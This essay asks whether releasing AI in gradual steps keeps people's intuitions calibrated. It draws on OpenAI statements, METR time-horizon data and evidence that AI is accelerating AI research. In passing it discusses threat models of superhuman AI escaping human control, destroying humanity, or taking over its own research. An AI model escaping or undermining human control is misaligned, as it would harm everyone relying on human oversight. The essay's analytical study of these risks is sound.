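# Does gradual AI deployment keep human intuition calibrated?

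## The argument that gradual arrival keeps intuition up to date

Gradual deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) means releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, instead of building one very powerful system in private before releasing it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls this policy iterative deployment and defends it mainly as a safety measure, arguing that people who have lived with a weak system should cope better with a stronger one. The policy also bears on a dispute about how much weight to give gut reactions about superhuman AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

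The dispute usually starts with some researchers' argument that superhuman AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Many listeners cannot say which step of the argument is wrong, but they find the conclusion too far-fetched to accept. Critics of this reaction answer that ordinary life has shaped people's sense of what is far-fetched, and it contains nothing like these machines. One reply is that if AI arrives gradually, people can correct their sense of what is plausible at every step, so nobody has to face the strange end state unprepared.

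### Intuition, calibration and the Moorean reply

An intuition is a judgment that comes quickly and without conscious inference. If a neighbour says he drove from London to Edinburgh, about 400 miles, in three hours, the listener disbelieves him before working out the speed.

Calibration is the match between confidence and truth. A person is well calibrated if, for any level of confidence *p*, a share *p* of the judgments they hold at that level turn out true. For example, it rains on about 80% of the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Recalibration means correcting confidence in light of outcomes. These definitions apply to intuitions once someone attaches even a rough confidence to them. "That could never happen" expresses a confidence near zero, so a person who says it about fifty forecasts, ten of which come true, is badly calibrated. Calibrated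 forecasts can still be useless. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated. People could likewise stay calibrated about AI by being vague, but that wouldn't answer an argument with a specific conclusion.

The Moorean reply is named after the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. Moore was surer that he had hands than he was of any premise in the sceptics' arguments, so he rejected a premise. People often reason this way. When shown an algebraic proof that 1 equals 2, they conclude that a step is faulty before they find the division by zero.

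Suppose two premises together entail a conclusion. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 90% must give the conclusion at least 80%, because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 20%. A listener who gives the conclusion only 1% must therefore lower their estimates for the premises or raise their estimate for the conclusion, and the Moorean lowers the estimates for the premises. One short argument about AI has roughly this form. Its premises are that superhuman AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Its conclusion is that superhuman AI endangers the human species. Rejecting the argument because its conclusion seems improbable is reasonable only if the listener has better grounds for the 1% than for the two 90% estimates.

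Philosophers disagree about how often that is so. Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, opposes the Moorean idea that common-sense propositions are more plausible than philosophical claims, and Thomas Kelly's view that people should keep their judgments about particular cases when general principles conflict with them. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander warns of a man who hears about evolution, finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into humans, and refuses to think about it any further. He reasons as the people around the napkin do, but he is wrong where they are right because his intuitions about deep time are not as good as theirs about arithmetic.

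### The objection and the reply to it

Any way of judging is reliable only within some range of cases, called its domain of validity. A driver's feel for stopping distance is good on dry tarmac and poor on ice, and the feeling itself doesn't warn the driver of the change. Critics of the Moorean reply think that superhuman AI likewise falls outside the range where intuition is reliable. The entry on the absurdity heuristic at LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, makes the general point. The heuristic is the habit of dismissing very unusual situations as impossible. It filters out a lot of nonsense, but it also makes people overconfident wherever they have no reason to expect intuition to model reality well, and the entry adds that the future usually looks absurd in advance.

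One reader made the point about AI specifically in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (2023), arguing that because nobody has seen anything like AI before, an intuition that catastrophe is absurd is liable to be very wrong. Earlier in the thread, the same reader had called a gradual build-up of AI both more likely and more desirable than a sudden leap, which shows that a person can believe in gradual progress and still distrust intuition about where it leads.

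Defenders of the gradual-arrival reply argue that people can update their intuitions as AI improves. A driver who meets a frozen road for the first time will misjudge it, but one who has driven every day since September, through wet leaves, slush and the first frosts, has made months of small corrections and brakes differently by January. On this view, AI is arriving in similar steps. People met chatbots that wrote bad poems, then chatbots that passed exams, then programs that could do an hour of a software engineer's work, and they could revise their expectations after each one. Superhuman AI will then be one short step beyond something familiar, and intuition will still be within its domain of validity when it arrives.

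### Seven premises

No single author has published this whole argument. The version below is reconstructed from company statements and the debate around them, with each premise stated in the form a defender would need.

| | Premise | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each generation of AI differs only a little from the last. | *How fast AI can improve before judgment falls behind* |
| 2 | The steps come slowly enough for people to adjust to one before the next arrives. | *How fast AI can improve before judgment falls behind* |
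| 3 | The people whose judgment matters actually meet each generation. | *Whether people encounter each new generation of AI* |
| 4 | Their experience with it gives them informative feedback. | *What users can learn from the systems they have* |
| 5 | Exposure corrects their judgment and does not merely dull it. | *Learning versus getting used to it* |
| 6 | Good judgment about one generation is nearly right about the next. | *Whether good judgment about one model carries over to the next* |
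| 7 | Calibration that people reach later supports trusting their intuition now. | *Whether future experience can vouch for present intuition* |

Premises 1 and 6 look alike, but the winter road example shows how they differ. Tyres lose much of their grip when the temperature drops only slightly, from two degrees above freezing to two below. Similarly, a small change in an AI system can greatly change what people should expect of it.

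The first six premises work together over repeated generations, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose *e* is the gap, in percentage points, between people's confidence and the truth about the current generation after they have spent some time with it. A new generation adds *d* points of error because it is different, and experience then reduces the total to a fraction *k* of its size, so the next gap is *k*(*e* + *d*). Over many generations the gap settles at *kd*/(1 − *k*). If *d* is 10 and *k* is 0.5, it settles at 10 points, and people are 20 points out on the day each new model appears. If *d* stays at 10 but people learn less between steps, so that *k* is 0.8, the gap settles at 40 points and is 50 on release day. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion that small steps do little good unless people learn a lot from each one does not depend on them. Premises 1 and 6 keep *d* small,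 and premises 2 to 5 keep *k* small.

That calculation doesn't help a person who is judging several generations ahead. If *d* is 10, ten steps that nobody has yet lived through add 100 points of possible error, which is the entire scale. Premises 1 to 6, if true, imply that the people who live alongside superhuman AI will judge it tolerably well. But people make the Moorean reply today, about systems that do not exist. The argument therefore also needs premise 7, which a defender can easily overlook.

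### What OpenAI and its critics have published

The best-known statement of the policy is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI said it wanted to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the real world. It argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and harms personally, adapt the economy and write regulation, all "while the stakes are relatively low". It said it wanted to minimize situations in which humanity gets only one attempt. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning without real-world experience very difficult.

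Those reasons match premises 2 and 3 closely and premise 4 loosely. The 2023 post comes closest to discussing calibration with the phrase "understand what's happening", but a government can understand that AI is disrupting schools without anyone having a sound sense of what the next model will do. OpenAI also made a forecast that is hard to reconcile with premise 2. It thought that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected the last stages of the transition to go fast even if the early ones went slowly. In that case, people would have less time to adjust just as the systems became least familiar.

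Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) set out the contrast behind premise 1. In a discontinuous world, AI goes from toy problems to changing everything in one moment. Developers can only practice for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one of a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI wrote that it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one.

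In the same document, OpenAI warned against assuming that present training methods will produce well-behaved systems by default, and it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This is a reservation about premise 6 from a company that stands to gain from it. It applies even to professional researchers, who can test a model in ways that customers cannot. If their lessons carry over only in part, the impressions of someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails are unlikely to carry over better. OpenAI also predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ from today's world more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, so intuition would have to change a great deal even if deployment were gradual.

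Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closest to giving the gradual-arrival reply. In *Ten years* (2025), a post for the company's anniversary, he wrote that OpenAI had released early versions of its technology "so that people can form intuitions" and so that society and the technology could evolve together. He gave no evidence that these intuitions become accurate, and people also form intuitions about things they badly misunderstand. Later in the post he predicted that people in 2035 will be capable of things we cannot easily imagine now. Anyone who accepts that prediction has a reason to doubt premise 7.

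His other remarks mix confidence in the policy with doubts about whether its conditions will hold. In a 2024 Stanford talk published by STVP, the university's entrepreneurship programme, he said that "AI and surprise don't go well together", but allowed that iterative deployment might one day stop being a good strategy. On television in December 2025, he worried about the rate of change and conceded that developers could fail to leave people time to adapt (*Fortune*, 2025). In *Our principles* (2026) he wrote that society has to contend with each new level of AI capability, which takes time, and denied that iterative deployment was the company's only safety strategy. He also expected the emergent behaviours of AI to become increasingly hard to predict, which casts some doubt on premise 6.

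The release of ChatGPT tests the reply directly. In a January 2023 interview, reproduced in the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman said that gradual release gives people an early sense of what the technology can and cannot do. OpenAI had announced the language model GPT-3 almost three years earlier and had sold access to it for about two and a half. A version of the model behind ChatGPT had been open to software developers for some ten months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was a small step from that model, and there had been ample time to adjust, yet it astonished the public. Altman said that the reaction should have been predictable and that he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated". He knew the model's abilities well but had misjudged how the public would respond. The public's surprise is more telling than Altman's error, because most people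 had never used the earlier systems. Premise 3 therefore failed for them, and the gradual progress in the developers' tools did not update their intuitions.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally, although his company's default plan was to build superintelligence directly, with no weaker products on the way. He said future AI is so unlike what people see now that even most AI researchers cannot imagine it, and that essays about it do not help. "You've got to be showing the thing," he said. He predicted that AI companies will become much more paranoid about safety once their systems start to feel powerful. Sutskever clearly expects exposure to correct judgment, as premises 4 and 5 require. But he expects it to correct the relaxed judgment that people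 hold now, which is a problem for a Moorean who cites him in defense of present intuition.

Critics of OpenAI's policy have mostly disputed the first two premises. In a 2023 post on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*, Scott Alexander wrote that a sincere gradualist would release one system, then wait until society had adapted to it and safety researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of these.

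In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that progress is continuous in the sense that matters. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible past jumps. He worries most about future jumps, at points where safety methods stop working and greater capability makes their failure more dangerous. He still supports iterative deployment for now, provided developers use it partly to find out when to stop. His position is coherent, because releasing AI step by step can be good policy even if the steps are uneven and nobody's intuition can be trusted on the next one. OpenAI's statements tend to join the question of whether gradual release is good policy with the question of whether progress is smooth enough for intuition to keep up.

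### Institutions, engineers and intuitions

Much of the argument's appeal comes from examples that support a related claim, that institutions adapt. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) cites building codes, fire standards and the growth of cybersecurity as precedents for living with a risky technology, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds seatbelts. A seatbelt protects drivers equally well whether or not they expect to crash. Fire codes exist largely because people's own sense of fire risk is not good enough.

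Engineers also learn from deployment, but that is a different process. Patel argued to Sutskever that aeroplanes crash far less per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are much harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed the failures and fixed them. This is a good argument for releasing AI early. But the knowledge went into airframes, checklists and source code, and passengers did not need to acquire any of it. Many are still more nervous on a flight than in a taxi, although the taxi is more dangerous per mile.

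Neither process gives individual people the accurate intuitions that the Moorean reply depends on. A society might regulate AI sensibly and engineers might make it steadily more reliable while most citizens and legislators had a poor sense of what it could do. OpenAI described something like this in a November 2025 post, which called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". The post also distinguished two schools of thought about the future. If AI is a normal technology, a view that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed at length, society gets a chance to adapt as it did to the printing press and the internet. If superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen, OpenAI did not expect the usual policy tools to be enough. The gradual-arrival reply fits the first of these futures, while the arguments that Mooreans reject are mostly about the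 second.

### The best case for the reply

Even so, people do sometimes learn to judge a technology well by using it. Driving is the clearest example. Humans did not evolve to judge a closing gap at sixty miles an hour, but after a few years of driving most adults do it many times a day with little conscious thought. Users of satellite navigation learn that its arrival times are usually accurate and that its shortcuts may follow unsuitable roads. People who type on phones learn which words autocorrect will get wrong. These are everyday observations, not measurements, and drivers remain overconfident about plenty of other things. But they do show that practice can extend the domain in which intuition is valid, even to situations that would have bewildered an earlier generation.

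Hundreds of millions of people get practice with AI by using chatbots, often daily, and see them fail in ways they wouldn't have learned to expect from an essay. The defender can also rely on a comparison. Someone who has worked with five successive generations of AI surely has a better feel for the sixth than someone who has only read about them, and nearly everyone would be worse placed if the sixth had been developed in secret and were the first they had seen. This is hard to deny, but intuition can be better than it would be without earlier exposure and still not be good enough to overrule an argument. Driving and autocorrect also have features that AI may lack. Cars change little from one year to the next, and mistakes show up at once, which is close to what psychologists require before they trust an expert's intuition.

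Defenders can also argue that evidence accumulates over a series of releases. In the comments under the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, one participant wrote that the idea of the first AGI setting off an explosive leap in capability was looking gradually less plausible as developers built more and more general systems that "persistently don't explode". An opponent disagreed, arguing that general intelligence is a threshold and that systems below it reveal little about systems above it. Asked what observation would change his mind, he said his view would be false if an AI could learn a new board game about as complex as chess from a written explanation, as well as an average human beginner could, and still no explosion followed. He then doubted that he would put much weight on the result.

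The second participant's reluctance to stand by a test weakens his position, and the first has the stronger argument on that point. But both had watched the same models come out and had drawn opposite lessons about the next one. They disagree about whether the systems released so far are the same kind of thing as the system they fear, and further releases below the threshold do not settle that question.

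## How fast AI can improve before judgment falls behind

The two commenters disagreed about whether general intelligence is a threshold, but even if it isn't, gradual deployment can fail to keep intuition calibrated. If AI improves smoothly but very fast, people may still be getting used to one generation when the next comes out. Premise 1 requires small steps between generations, and premise 2 requires enough time between them. The record since 2023 supports premise 1 fairly well. Premise 2 is much less certain, partly because it depends on how quickly people revise their sense of what AI can do, which the organisations that measure AI don't track.

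### Continuous progress can still be fast

Researchers call the transition from AI that is useful but limited to AI far more capable than people "takeoff". A takeoff is continuous if capability passes through every level in between. A continuous takeoff can still leave people little time to think about each level, just as a car that reaches 60 miles an hour in three seconds gives a passenger little time to think about 20 or 40.

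The best-known definition of a slow takeoff is from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly twice China's rate during its boom decades, so even a slow takeoff would be very strange to live through. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought imperfect AI would transform the economy before anyone built superhuman AI. If he is right, people will have at least four years of evidence that is hard to miss.

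Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, objected in 2020 to measuring takeoff by economic output. He argued that what matters is when people can no longer change how things turn out, and that this could happen before AI has much effect on output. For example, a company might automate its own research while the national accounts still looked normal. A Moorean who waits for the economy to look odd before worrying could then start worrying too late.

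Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff counts the work that AI *could* do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy, weighted by its value, to being able to do all of it. At a steady pace, that would be about 27 percentage points a year, so a person whose picture of AI was six months old would underestimate it by about 13 points. Davidson expected progress to speed up, since AI that does research helps to build its successors.

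### Small steps, close together

Researchers most often measure the pace of AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes updated estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. Then it gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time to find the horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually works several times faster than the people do.

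*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A commentary on the same data, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates a doubling time of about 105 days for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

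The steps between individual models look modest by comparison. On its newer tasks, METR measured time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Each of these models beat the one before by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.3, and other models fell in between. None of these steps resembles the leap OpenAI once planned for, from toy problems to changing everything, so premise 1 holds on this measure. But the horizon grew twelvefold in only about a year, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6.

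There may be an exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single step change, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks data from unreleased models rules out that explanation and shows a general acceleration. Either reading is awkward for the gradual-arrival reply, because the step change conflicts with premise 1 and the acceleration with premise 2.

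A doubling of AI time horizons also represents more progress now than it did when horizons were a few minutes long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

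Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. People who judge these systems by feel are trying to keep up with abilities that specialists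 can measure only to within a factor of two or so.

### How far behind a steady learner stays

The earlier toy calculation can show how pace and learning combine if it tracks capability instead of percentage points of error. It is still an illustration, and its numbers describe nobody in particular. Measure capability in doublings, so that it is a logarithm, and suppose it rises by *g* doublings each period, while people close a fraction *a* of the gap between their picture of AI and the truth (so the earlier *k* is 1 − *a*). The gap, *G*, then settles at

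*G* = *g*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

If *g* is 1 and *a* is 0.5, people stay one doubling behind and picture a system half as capable as the real one. If *a* is 0.2, they stay four doublings behind and picture one a sixteenth as capable. Both lags stay constant while growth is steady. This gives the gradual-arrival reply some support, because fast growth doesn't by itself make people fall further and further behind.

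A gap that stays constant in doublings still grows in hours. An estimate that is one doubling behind is one hour too low when the true horizon is two hours, and 32 hours too low when it is 64.

The gap grows when AI improvement accelerates. If growth rises from one doubling per period to two and stays there, the person who closes half the gap each period ends up two doublings behind instead of one. The slow learner's gap grows from four doublings to eight, reaching just under six after three periods. If growth rises by *h* doublings every period, the gap keeps widening, by *h*(1 − *a*)/*a* each period.

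Defenders of gradual deployment can fairly object that people learn how fast AI improves as well as how capable it is. Someone who has owned six phones expects the seventh to be better and knows roughly by how much. Suppose a person predicts each new system's ability by adding the improvement they expect to their estimate of the current one, then adjusts both the estimate and the expected improvement according to how surprised they are. If AI improves steadily, their surprise shrinks to zero and no permanent gap remains between their estimate and its actual ability.

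This person's predictions go wrong when the growth rate changes. Suppose they correct their estimate of the current level by half of each surprise and their estimate of the growth rate by a fifth of it, and growth jumps from one doubling per period to two. The next five systems surprise them by 1.0, 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 doublings. The second surprise is larger than the first because their estimate of the current level is now too low, as well as their estimate of the growth rate. If growth keeps rising by *h* every period, the surprise settles at five times *h*.

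Most people try a system, form a view and keep it until something prompts them to change it, rather than updating every few months. The table gives the factor by which such a person underestimates the time horizon.

| Doubling time | Picture six months old | Picture one year old |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 131 days | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 105 days | 3.3 | 11 |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 |

A six-month-old impression of AI was fairly harmless when time horizons doubled every seven months. A person who remembered an AI managing one-hour jobs would meet one that managed jobs of nearly two hours. At the pace since 2024, they would meet one that managed four-hour jobs. Christiano's four years of warning also look shorter when measured in doublings. Even at 196 days per doubling, the time horizon would grow about 170-fold in four years.

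### The evidence that progress is speeding up

If AI improved at a constant pace, even a very fast one, people could learn to allow for the gap between their judgment and what AI can do. The best evidence against a constant pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

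Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by doing research work that people used to do, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

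The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR said this lower number could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

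Even so, a doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a larger speed-up in research labour inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the labour must speed up by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because she also allows for the easy discoveries running out sooner.

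She compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Premise 2 is about the time people outside have to adjust, and that time may not increase even if the amount of research between one model and the next grows tenfold.

Which case of the tracking model applies depends on whether the acceleration will feed on itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (November 2026) wrote that AI is much better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster. He thought the findings ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold progress back, since extra labour had already roughly doubled the pace. But he wrote that shortages could still slow progress later, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself ever faster, is far from inevitable. On that view, the pace might double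 once and then hold steady. People's sense of AI would take time to catch up, but would then be no less accurate than if they had learned the new rate from the start.

### How the professional trackers did

Forecasters who track these numbers professionally are about the closest real example of the person in the model who learns the growth rate, so their 2026 results are a good test of how much that learning helps.

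In January, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 in case progress had sped up, and her 80th percentile at 40. In early March, she wrote that these forecasts already seemed much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she did not take it literally. Still, she had allowed for faster progress in January and concluded within two months that she hadn't allowed enough.

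The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had a bigger surprise in the autumn. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings meant AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from a detailed model, and even the most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

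They moved their forecasts sharply earlier as a result. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

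The same group had made the opposite error not long before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%. They now estimate that the speed-up from AI is about five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, so both can be right. But anyone who relaxed because of the February result would have been poorly prepared by November.

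A 4% event sometimes happens, so a single miss does not prove that anyone is badly calibrated, and not everybody missed. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly by how many specialists were surprised, including METR's own staff. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and he thought the companies had been saying the same thing loudly for some time. Following the right sources closely can evidently keep a person up to date, but most of the people whose intuitions matter here do not read the technical reports that AI companies publish with their models.

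### Slow change outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the strongest reason to think that people will have time to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through workplaces and institutions. They argue that AI's effects depend on diffusion, which goes only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factory owners got little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around them. In hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow diffusion further. They cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI use has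 grown a great deal since then, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

Newer evidence supports part of this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons he derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, a bigger gap than the slow learner's lag in the tracking model. This suggests that what people choose to keep up with matters at least as much as how fast they do it.

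METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test from the November update in which models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

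Spending on AI, however, is growing faster than factory electrification did. Benjamin Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year when he wrote in 2026, which is a doubling every four months. Much of the rise comes from Anthropic, which has grown faster than OpenAI and now makes up more of the total, so the figures don't show that each company's growth is speeding up. Revenue that starts very small can also grow like this for years before it matters much to world output.

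If Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right, AI's effects arrive slowly, which gives people, firms and legislators time to cope with them. But the Moorean's judgment is about what superhuman AI could do, and slow diffusion can make people worse at judging that. A clerk whose office adopts AI over ten years sees the systems the office has bought, set up and approved. If the best systems improve quickly during that time, the clerk's smooth, reassuring experience is of AI several generations old.

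Diffusion is also fastest inside AI companies, where speed matters most for premise 2. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for hospitals to approve it or for customers to retrain their staff. The acceleration METR reported at Anthropic is an effect of this internal use.

### What would have to be true for premise 2

The tracking model gives a rough test. If there are *g* doublings per period, people must close at least *g*/(*g* + *m*) of the gap each period to stay within *m* doublings of the truth. With a six-month period and an arbitrary tolerance of one doubling, they must close about 48% of the gap each period when the doubling time is 196 days and 67% when it is 89 days. If the pace doubled again, they would have to close 80%.

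Premise 2 could still hold despite METR's evidence if the acceleration is a one-time change of pace. Anthropic's index would then keep growing at about twice the old rate through 2027, instead of three or four times, and forecasters would be less surprised as they learned the new rate. The premise is also more likely to hold if the figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth than 1.9, or if the gains stay within tasks that a computer can grade. Premise 2 would fail for most people if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right. AI would then go from doing much of the research at one company to outperforming the best human researchers in about a year, and someone who updates their view of AI twice a year would correct it only twice in that time.

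Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence would need to establish two things that it does not establish now. The first is that the abilities people worry about cannot do serious harm until they have been adopted as slowly as office software was, with time for the public to notice what is happening. The second is that what people see during adoption is a fair guide to what the best systems can do. The first claim is plausible for an AI that harms people through a badly run hospital, but much less so for one that a developer uses to build its successor.

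Both sides also need the fraction *a*, which nobody in this dispute has supplied. METR could estimate it cheaply. Each time it measures a new model, it could ask the same few thousand people to guess the longest task the model completes half the time, once before they use the model and again after a month of using it.

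## Whether people encounter each new generation of AI

Premise 3 requires that the people whose judgment matters encounter each generation of AI. Premise 1 does not guarantee this, because AI can be gradual in development without being gradual in deployment. Development is gradual when the best system inside a laboratory improves in small steps, and deployment is gradual when the systems available to people outside do. If a company improved a private model every month for two years and sold only the last version, its customers would get all two years of improvement at once, even though its engineers had seen 24 small changes.

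The premise also depends on whose intuition we mean. An AI company's researchers use a new model weeks or months before anyone else. Officials and outside testers may get early access, or only a briefing. Paying customers get the best model on sale, free users often get a weaker one, and people who don't use AI hear about new models in the news. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe too far-fetched to believe could belong to any of these groups, but very few people work at AI companies or test models for governments.

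### GPT-2, one model in four sizes

Deployment can also be gradual after development has finished. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into gibberish. OpenAI feared malicious use, so it held back the full model and released a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1,558 million, came out in November. Each version was two to three times the size of the one before.

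OpenAI used the time before GPT-2's full release to study the model. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Software for detecting machine-written text was at best about 95% accurate, and OpenAI thought a detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy to work. Four research organisations were also analysing the full model during this period.

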